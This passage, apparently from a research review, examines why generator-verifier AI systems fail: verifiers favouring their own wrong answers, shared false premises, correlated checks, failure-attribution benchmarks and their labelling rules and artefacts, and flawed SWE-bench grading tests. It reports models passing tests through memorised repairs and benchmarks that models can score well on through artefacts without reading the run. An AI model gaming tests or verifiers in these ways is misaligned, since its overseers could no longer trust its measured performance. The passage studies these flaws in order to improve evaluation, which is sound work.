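| Verifier | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
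| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

All six odds ratios are well above 1, so generally permissive verifiers and unusually convincing errors can't fully explain the result. But the ratios don't identify the mechanism. A verifier might misread an image the same way it did when answering the question, or it might favour answers in its own style, whether or not they are correct. The comparison group also includes related models, such as Gemma and MedGemma. If related models share errors, the ratios understate the contrast with an unrelated model.

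Jin and colleagues tested whether verifiers favour their own answers in general, using a smaller experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On average, verifiers accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by 17.6 percentage points when the answers were wrong and 10.5 points when they were correct. The difference of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) suggests that general favouritism does not explain the whole effect. But most of the effect also appears on correct answers, and the difference in odds ratios was not statistically significant for any of the six models individually.

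Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again gives better evidence of shared mistakes. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the new answer was correct only 8% of the time and repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, 76% of the time. A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem again will often make the same mistake.

### How general is self-preference?

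Other studies of self-preference try different ways to control for answer quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds each answer fixed and compares the rank it receives from the model that wrote it with its average rank from other judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer by a model of similar ability. Without that comparison, a judge's errors on hard questions can look like bias.

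With such controls, self-preference varies a good deal between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own on at least one measure. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated one another's work. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave their own work high scores, but the other judges also scored it highly. When the analysis allowed self-preference to vary by judge, the average was not significant on any dimension, though individual judges differed widely.

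A verifier can also be biased towards models from its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, used a regression with terms for the judge and the model being judged, and found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family. The large effects in the medical study therefore may not hold for other models and tasks, and a team that uses one model as both generator and verifier would need to measure that model's bias directly.

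### A false premise given to both parts

A generator and a verifier can also fail together because they received the same misleading information. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Verification Trap* with five coding models and three benchmarks. They added a false statement to each task description, such as that an input list is always sorted, but left the actual task and the hidden tests unchanged. As a control, they added a true but irrelevant statement instead.

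The generator wrote 64 programs per task. A model then wrote tests from the same altered description, and the system returned the program that passed the largest share of them. In one example, the returned program assumed that every number after the first even number in a list was also even. None of the tests contained a list that would expose this mistake, although the 64 programs included a correct one.

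The table shows how the false premise changed the results, in rounded percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Success | Coverage | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | −5.0 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | −13.8 | −6.5 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | −13.3 | −8.7 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | −7.9 | +0.4 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MBPP | −6.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
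| All eleven combinations, pooled | −8.4 | −4.1 | +4.3 |

Selection loss rose in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, although the rise was statistically significant on its own in only four. A weaker generator can raise selection loss even if the verifier hasn't changed, so the rise alone doesn't show that the verifier got worse. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model kept the same coverage on MBPP, but its single-attempt success rate fell from 70.6% to 58.5%.

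He and colleagues measured the share of tests with list inputs that used an unsorted list, which could expose the false premise. On HumanEval+, the false premise lowered this share by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 12.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 18.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model (from 40.6% to 21.8%). The irrelevant statement hardly changed the share. On MBPP, the false premise lowered it by between 11.8 and 18.7 points.

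To isolate the verifier's contribution, they kept the same set of programs, which the 7-billion-parameter model had written for HumanEval+ under the false premise, and removed the premise only from the verifier's prompt. Selection loss fell by 2.9 points when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the tests, 7.9 points when the 32-billion-parameter model did, and 4.3 points when GPT-4o-mini did.

The first of these figures shows that the split between coverage and selection can mislead. For the 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, selection loss rose by only 0.4 points, so the split attributes almost all of the 5.0-point drop in success to the generator. Yet correcting the verifier's prompt alone recovered 2.9 of those points. Selection loss can stay level when coverage drops because a task with no correct candidate can no longer count as a selection failure. The three reductions correspond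 to only four, eleven and six tasks out of 140, so their order may be due to chance.

This experiment compares putting a misleading premise in both prompts with putting it in the generator's prompt only. Measuring the full interaction would also require the reverse case, in which the generator receives the correct description and only the verifier is misled.

Adding more tests of the same kind barely helped. Going from 5 to 30 tests left the selection loss unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by 2.6 points on MBPP. The next table compares several remedies for the 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+. The auditor in the last two rows separately checks each program's robustness without relying on the premise.

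| Remedy | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.0% | +1.0 |
| More candidates | 76.7% | −0.4 |
| New candidates written to be robust | 77.7% | +0.7 |
| Auditor that ignores the premise | 81.8% | +4.7 |
| Same auditor, used more extensively | 82.4% | +5.4 |

The best result recovered about 42% of the selection loss. The new candidates included correct programs for tasks that had none before, but the original verifier rarely selected them.

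Features describing the tests, including the share with unsorted lists, predicted which tasks had selection failures little better than chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Features of the programs' scores and results raised this to 0.85. The first result fits less well with the explanation that missing counterexamples caused the failures, since selection should then have failed on the tasks with few unsorted lists in their tests. The experiment shows that the premise harmed the verifier's tests, but how that harm led to particular wrong choices is less certain.

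A verifier can also inherit an error from the generator's output. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that when a model wrote tests after writing faulty code, the tests detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. Some of the tests matched the faulty code and so confirmed the mistake.

### Repeated checks with shared blind spots

Requiring several checks can catch errors that one check misses. Suppose the running example's verifier checks each candidate repeatedly, and the system returns the candidate only if every check accepts it. A wrong candidate passes one check 20% of the time. If the checks were independent, it would pass two checks 4% of the time and three checks 0.8% of the time.

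Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption that all errors are equally easy to detect. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and α varies from one wrong answer to another. The probability that a wrong answer passes k checks is then the average of α^k over all the generator's wrong answers, not the average of α raised to the power k. With p as the proportion of candidates that are correct, and ignoring false rejections,

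proportion of returned answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × average of α^k)

Suppose the verifier always accepts a particular 10% of the running example's wrong candidates and accepts each of the others with probability 1/9 on each check. The overall false acceptance rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 20%. Wrong candidates pass two checks with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or 11.1%, rather than the 4% expected if the checks erred independently.

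| Checks | Wrong candidates that pass, if independent | Correct among those returned, if independent | Wrong candidates that pass, with a blind spot | Correct among those returned, with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68.2% | 20% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 91.5% | 11.1% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98.2% | 10.1% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% | 10.0% | 81.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 10% | 81.1% |

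The second check adds 11.2 points and the third only 1.5. Each check removes mainly the errors that are easy to detect, so the errors left for later checks are harder to detect. The first check accepts 20% of the wrong candidates that reach it, the second 56% and the third 91%, although all three use the same verifier. Repeated sampling similarly left mostly hard tasks for later attempts.

Returns also diminish when every error has some chance of being caught. In Han's main example, half the answers are correct, a check accepts 30% of wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the returned answers are correct, compared with 99.8% if the verdicts were independent, so assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of 20. After ten checks, the factor is about 3,000.

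Adding more checks can make results worse when the checks reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers on average, but few correct answers are almost certain to pass it. The share of returned answers that are correct peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because the later checks eliminate correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

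The model reduces everything that the checks have in common to one number per answer, and Han tested it only on simulated data. Still, it suggests a practical way to estimate the correlation, which needs only two verdicts on each of a sample of wrong answers. The ceiling is harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish a group of errors that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time, while fifty could.

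The sample has to come from the generator that the verifier will check, and its correct labels have to come from a source other than the verifier, because statistics based on the verifier's own verdicts don't show its blind spots. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator on corrections to its rejected answers, the error rate estimated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32%.

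### Does a different model family help?

Han recommends making the verifier fail differently from the generator, for example by using another model family or another source of evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the first idea with 15 models from five families. Both models in a pair judged the same true and false claims, without generating anything themselves, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one.

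If two models accept false claims at rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple trained classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

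The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family is slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, joint acceptance is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's own output, so family could matter more there. But belonging to different families is poor evidence that two models miss different errors, and choosing a verifier from another family doesn't make up for lower accuracy.

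### Failures that belong to the pairing

Detecting an interaction between generators and verifiers is easier than explaining it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this problem for a design with two generators and two verifiers. Such a design yields only one number for the interaction, after the separate effects of the generators and verifiers are removed. Researchers can't tell from that number whether the interaction comes from a model's familiarity with its own work or from some other match between a verifier and a set of answers, such as the answers' style or their difficulty for that verifier. Larger designs can compare related models with unrelated ones, and similar models with dissimilar ones.

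The size of an interaction also depends on the scale on which it is measured. In the balanced experiment by Jin and colleagues, HuatuoGPT-Vision favoured its own answers by 18.1 points when they were wrong and 8.1 points when they were correct. Measured in odds, the preference was nearly the same in both cases (a ratio of 0.99). Anyone who attributes a failure to the pairing therefore needs to state the scale.

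The effect of replacing the generator or verifier can depend on which model fills the other role, which makes it hard to attribute failures to either part alone. Suppose model B is no better than model A in either role, and the two share no blind spots. Each accepts 76 of every 100 wrong answers it writes itself, while accepting only 50 of every 100 the other writes. If A fills both roles, replacing either part with B prevents 26 false acceptances per 100 wrong answers, but replacing both prevents none.

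Replacing either part prevents 26 false acceptances when it is done first and adds 26 when it is done second, so both Shapley values are zero. Neither part is assigned any blame, even though replacing either one alone would prevent about a third of the false acceptances. Those 26 failures result from using model A in both roles, and no score for A as a generator or as a verifier can represent them.

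## Labelled logs of failed runs

When a generator and a verifier act many times in one run, researchers often have no frozen candidate pool and no perfect part to substitute. They have only the log, a numbered list of what each part wrote and did. An annotator reads the log of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the step that caused the failure, called the decisive step. Researchers then measure how often a language model given the same log identifies the same agent and step.

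Later datasets of this kind followed Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles share a task. Experts labelled each run with the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs, but the right step in only 14.2%.

### How the labelling rule chooses the culprit

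Under Who&When's rule, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the annotator names the earliest.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller rule for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Annotators look for the earliest decision that established the failure and whose correction would have left a correct answer possible. They may not choose a later repetition, or the final answer, if an earlier commitment had already set the agent on the wrong course. When a search returns misleading material, they label the message that made the search if the search itself was faulty, and otherwise the first message that misused the result. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), an automatic method, also give priority to the earlier step when a later one only repeats or amplifies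 a mistake.

An invented log shows what this preference does to a generator and a verifier:

- **Step 3:** the generator writes a program that crashes on an empty list.
- **Step 5:** the verifier runs tests that include no empty list, and accepts the program.
- **Step 8:** the generator adds a feature and leaves the fault in place.
- **Step 10:** the verifier reviews the program again and approves it.
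- **Step 11:** the system submits the program without further checks.

A correct program at step 3 would have prevented the failure, as would a rejection at step 5 or step 10 if the generator had then fixed the fault. A rule that selects the earliest error assigns the failure to the generator at step 3, while a rule that selects the last missed chance to recover assigns it to the verifier at step 10.

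In any system with a generator and a verifier, the verifier can accept a wrong candidate only after the generator has written one, so the earliest-error rule attributes every false acceptance to the generator. It attributes a failure to the verifier only when the generator made no relevant mistake, such as when the verifier rejects a correct answer. In the invented filtering system with 100 tasks, the earliest-error rule attributes all 10 wrong outputs that users received to the generator, while the last-chance rule attributes them all to the verifier.

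Some benchmarks label the later point. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions one by Barke and colleagues that labels the first unrecoverable failure. A run is recoverable while the verifier can still reject the faulty program, so the first unrecoverable step in the invented log is the approval at step 10. Two benchmarks could therefore contain the same logs but label different parts as the source of the failure in nearly all of them.

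### Runs with several defensible labels

Both rules assume that one step deserves the label. Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and kept 1,243, discarding about a quarter. They discarded runs with several independent errors of similar weight, an ambiguous question, an incomplete log or an answer that was actually acceptable. The remaining runs are therefore easier to attribute than failures in general.

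Each run had one annotator, who started from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so the labels can't be used to estimate how often a second expert would have chosen a different step. The annotators did mark a range of neighbouring messages, on average 4.3 messages long, that they considered equally defensible.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that accounts for disagreement between experts about which steps caused a failure. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so they will fault different steps. Three experts independently read 289 logs and recorded whether each step helped cause the failure. For each step they faulted, they explained why and described what the agent should have done instead. The benchmark ranks steps by the share of experts who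 faulted them, so a step that all three named comes first. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases.

When experts disagree that much, a model that misses one expert's label may still have given an answer that another would accept. When In and colleagues sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. They conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from assuming a single right answer, not from a lack of ability. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because lucky matches also become more common when several answers are accepted and several attempts are allowed.

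Other datasets support the premise that failed runs usually contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that 81% of the 143 runs in the TRAIL benchmark have more than one marked error, with an average of four. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, describe a method that can return several pairs of agent and error type. It first checks whether the whole log supports a hypothesis such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements", then looks for the agents responsible. They chose this order because some errors, such as poor coordination, can't be seen in any one agent's messages.

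Experts agree more on coarser questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) for labels that separate an agent's limitations from defects in the task.

### Larger datasets and better scores

Naagarajan and Streif report that by October 2026, the best published step accuracy on Who&When had reached 52% for algorithm-assembled systems and 28% for a hand-designed system. Part of the progress came from training models specifically to attribute failures. *AgenTracer* describes a way to produce labelled failures automatically, by injecting faults and replaying runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those failures. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

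Failures in longer runs remain difficult to attribute. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 complete failed runs in which people had labelled the responsible role and the earliest decisive step. The best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The paper's own method, which organises the records and the instructions that agents passed to each other, raised this to 24.1% with the same model and identified the right role in 51.1%.

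*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses logs that have a median length of 286,000 tokens (word fragments) and include the verifier's outputs. Repeatedly prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simply letting it continue raised the score only to 0.479. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant passage. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 50 runs.

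Liang and colleagues have a model read each log three times: once without a fixed procedure, once backwards from conditions in the question that the evidence doesn't support, and once forwards from a plan of what the question requires. In a final call, the same model compares the three reports and must cite messages to support its decision. With GPT-5.5, this procedure identified the exact step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best alternative. On a sample of 300 runs, replacing the final comparison with a simple vote lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.3%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make an attribution reliable, and recommends storing their proposals separately from the attribution that a person signs.

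Two newer datasets address weaknesses in the logs and the labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, which records what each agent received as well as what it wrote, and includes an environment for rerunning the system. The recorded inputs can show whether a verifier misjudged a faulty program or received a different file, which a log containing only the verdict "accepted" can't show. The dataset is small. *ReCast* (2026) evaluates methods on two of its subsets, which together hold 175 failed runs with an average of 25 steps to choose from.

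*Who&When Pro* creates failures so that no human has to judge which step was at fault. It exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, injects an error at a chosen step, and keeps the run if it fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video, each with a known faulty step. The method builds in the earliest-error rule, because the label stays on the injected error even if a verifier could have caught it later.

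### Scoring well without reading the run

An attribution method can also score well by exploiting which positions in a run are labelled most often. Naagarajan and Streif tested simple rules that always name the first, middle or last step. Their main data came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline or retail requests from a simulated customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

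The label marks the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct final state. Most failures had no such change, because the agent had stopped early or handed the customer to a human. In those cases, the label marks the point where the agent did so.

| Agent and type of request | Failed runs | "Always the last step" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 110 | 96% |
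| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 34 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 39 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-27B, airline | 27 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 47 | 15% |

In the first three groups, the rule beat every method that read the runs. The Qwen agent more often failed by making a harmful change, which could come earlier in the run.

Naagarajan and Streif attribute the high scores to the labelling convention. In a larger set of 596 failures by the 8B agent, they replayed the correct actions and confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. When they scored only failures with a confirmed step, the positional rules did little better than chance. But the convention may not explain the high scores in every group. Of the 34 airline failures in the table, 12 had a confirmed step, and the last-step rule was right on 30. At least eight of the 12 confirmed steps must therefore have come last.

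A model's score depends heavily on the definition of "decisive" it uses. Mistral-Small-24B identified the labelled step in 41% of the 8B agent's airline failures and 5% of the 70B agent's. When the researchers specified that the decisive step of an unfinished run is the point where the agent gave up, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. Most of its apparent errors on the 8B agent's failures came from using a different rule, not from misreading the log.

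Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best positional rule, meaning one that picks a step by its position alone. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the algorithm-assembled systems, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time for the hand-designed one. The best published scores are well above these, at 52% and 28% respectively, so position alone does not explain the later progress. But one of the best results in the original Who&When study is lower than the last-step rule's score. On the search-agent benchmark, the label falls on the final answer in 17% of runs, so the last-step rule would do poorly there too.

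### Traces of the injected error

Benchmarks with injected errors can contain other cues that reveal the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) looked for such cues in three of these benchmarks, including Who&When Pro. In one Who&When Pro run, an agent in a text-based household game says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the agent had not found it. Recognising this error should require comparing the two steps.

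Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%. Using only the agent's written reasoning, the classifier also found the faulty step in 95.2% of another system's 3,276 runs. The wording may carry traces of the fault injection, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would notice it without the rest of the log. The tests can't distinguish these explanations.

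A second cue is certainly an artefact. In 310 of the 311 household runs (99.7%), the injected error can be found by naming the last step with any written reasoning from the agent, because the steps that the system generated afterwards contain none.

To test whether models use this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had depended on it much. Models they had trained on the benchmark's labels started at 99.7% or above and lost between 31 and 99 points. An attribution model trained on these runs would therefore score well on the benchmark but often pick the wrong step when the cue is absent.

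The other two benchmarks show how a summary score can mislead:

- **AFTraj** mixes injected and natural failures. A classifier that sees one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 both score 50.3%. The classifier leads on injected failures (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 leads on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). They tie only because two-thirds of the test set is injected.
- **Aegis** asks for the set of faulty agents. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. When only the exact set counts, blaming everyone scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

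The natural failures in AFTraj are a better guide to deployed systems than the injected ones, because errors in deployed systems also occur naturally. But there are only 55 natural failures, and they come mostly from different kinds of task than the injected ones, which may account for part of the gap.

### What counts as a verification failure

Some datasets label the kind of failure instead of its location. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sort failures into 14 modes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists their three broader categories as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Each label applies to a whole run, as In and colleagues point out. A verification label therefore shows that checking went wrong somewhere in the run, but not that a better check would have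 prevented the failure.

The root causes that Liang and colleagues assigned to their 1,243 search failures show how much the number of verification failures depends on what that category includes.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or inspected the key evidence | 22.8% |
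| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Used a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Gave an answer without evidence, for no more specific reason | 3.0% |

Verification errors account for 16% of these failures if verification means only checking sources, 36% if it also includes rejecting answers that break a stated condition, and 63% if it also includes choosing among candidates. These agents have no separate verifier, so the categories describe jobs that one model performed. Percentages for "verification failures" from different taxonomies can be compared only if the taxonomies define verification the same way.

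The table also shows a split roughly similar to the one between coverage loss and selection loss. Agents that searched little failed through coverage gaps in 29% to 33% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for agents that searched heavily. The heavy searchers more often mishandled candidates or conditions, much as drawing more candidates turns coverage loss into selection loss. The comparison covers only eight agents, which also differ in other ways.

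In a quarter of failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in material the agent had retrieved. This was true even of 12% of the failures labelled as coverage gaps, so that label doesn't guarantee that the answer was missing.

### Declines that no judge made

A system's own records can mislead an analyst even before anyone annotates them. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a pipeline that checks answers to science and mathematics problems. A solver model answers the problem, and a formalizer model rewrites the answer as a chain of steps, each with a justification. Language-model judges check the steps, and the pipeline then certifies or declines the answer.

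A recorded "decline" often doesn't reflect a judge's decision. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 ended in execution errors. The other 88 ended as follows.

| What happened | Problems |
|---|---|
| The formalizer produced an invalid chain, and no judge ever saw one | 52 |
| The formalizer rejected the answer, and no judge saw it | 15 |
| The last chain was invalid, but an earlier one had reached a judge | 8 |
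| Other endings, after a chain had reached a judge | 13 |

In 67 of the 88 completed cases, no judge assessed the argument. In 117 of its 277 responses, the formalizer made the trivial mistake of putting the label of a fact in the space meant for the answer.

Replacing the formalizer while keeping the same judges raised the share of attempts that the pipeline certified from 14.5% to 30.0%, and the share of certified answers that were correct from 81% to 90%. An analyst who read the declines as verdicts would expect less improvement from this change, and might try to make the judges more lenient instead. Gupta and colleagues did not trace the construction failures in both versions, so they can't say whether the new formalizer was more capable or just better at following the required format.

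Execution errors cause similar confusion if a log records only whether the system answered. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one version of the pipeline certified 19 of 90 attempts. Of the 71 attempts without an answer, it recorded 2 as declines. The other 69 did not finish, nearly all because the software stalled.

Whether to count the formalizer as part of the verifier is also a choice. The 67 cases are refusals by the verifier if that term covers everything between the solver's answer and the user, but not if it covers only the judges, which had no part in them.

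## Failures that belong to the test, the task or the environment

Every division of blame described so far depends on the ground-truth check. The check rejects correct work if it is too strict and accepts wrong work if it is too weak. Either error changes the number of failures counted and which component is blamed for them.

Take the invented selection system from the first section, with 100 tasks and five candidates per task, and suppose the check is wrong in one of two ways:

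- **Too strict:** On 10 tasks that the generator solved, the hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so every correct candidate fails. The system had returned a correct candidate on 8 of these tasks and a wrong one on 2.
- **Too weak:** The check accepts 15 of the 24 wrong answers that the system returned, 6 on tasks with a correct candidate and 9 on tasks without one. It makes no other mistakes.

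| Invented counts, out of 100 tasks | Accurate check | Too strict | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70 | 62 | 85 |
| Coverage | 80 | 70 | 89 |
| Coverage loss | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| Selection loss | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 24 | 32 | 9 |

The strict check adds ten tasks to the coverage loss, although the generator solved all ten. The selection loss falls, because the two tasks where the verifier chose badly now seem to have had no correct candidate. But the verifier looks worse than it is if we judge it by the wrong answers it accepted, because eight correct programs count as false acceptances.

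The weak check misses 15 of the verifier's 24 wrong acceptances. It could also count correct rejections as verifier errors. On five tasks, the verifier correctly rejected all five candidates. If the weak check would have accepted any candidate on one of these tasks, that task would move from the coverage loss to the selection loss.

Labels of responsible agents and steps inherit these errors, since annotators look for a culprit only in runs that the check has failed.

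### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from past repairs to open-source software, and grades a new repair with the tests that developers wrote for the original one. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In the February 2026 audit mentioned earlier, at least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

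Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious defects. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct alternative could lack. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous defects. One task came from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

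These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The audit found about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but it didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Starting from failures is also a poor way to find weak tests, because wrong work that passes them counts as success.

OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, so it stopped reporting scores and recommended that other developers do the same. One reason was defective tests. Another was that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original repairs or details of task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from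 the software's later release notes.

An overly strict test doesn't penalise all generators equally. A generator that has memorised the original repair can pass where one that works only from the description fails. If an analyst replaced the second generator with the first, measured coverage would rise partly because of memorisation.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but retracted that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's follow-up audit, engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% to be broken. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers identified as the main defect in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

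### Errors in both directions

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all of SWE-bench Verified and the public SWE-bench Pro tasks for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct repair. They flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the Pro tasks. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

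In one flagged task, a date form must not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". If a repair makes the form return the numbers the user typed, as it already does for other invalid dates, it prevents the crash but fails the test.

Hard tasks might have low success rates for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open. When they regraded 2,186 failed repairs with the looser tests, 61% passed. This is an upper limit on the share that the original tests had wrongly rejected, because a looser test also accepts more incorrect repairs. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed repairs passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the repairs that the researchers inspected fixed the reported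 problem but missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered.

Tests in the same benchmark also accept wrong repairs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write plausible but wrong repairs, and then write tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). In one task, the repair must convert a password to text before another program can use it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed.

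Strengthening the tests removed about 73 solved tasks per agent on average. Counting every repair that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add 33 to 60 per submission. These errors partly cancel in a success rate, so the rate could be roughly right even if the tasks counted as failures are largely the wrong ones.

Adding tests can also introduce errors. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternative repairs. They also describe an older experiment in which the program under repair was the PHP interpreter. The test software ran on the repaired interpreter, so a faulty repair could affect its own test results. *RoboBugBench* (2026) criticises one-sided audits, including the original screening of SWE-bench Verified, which measured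 only whether tests wrongly rejected valid repairs.

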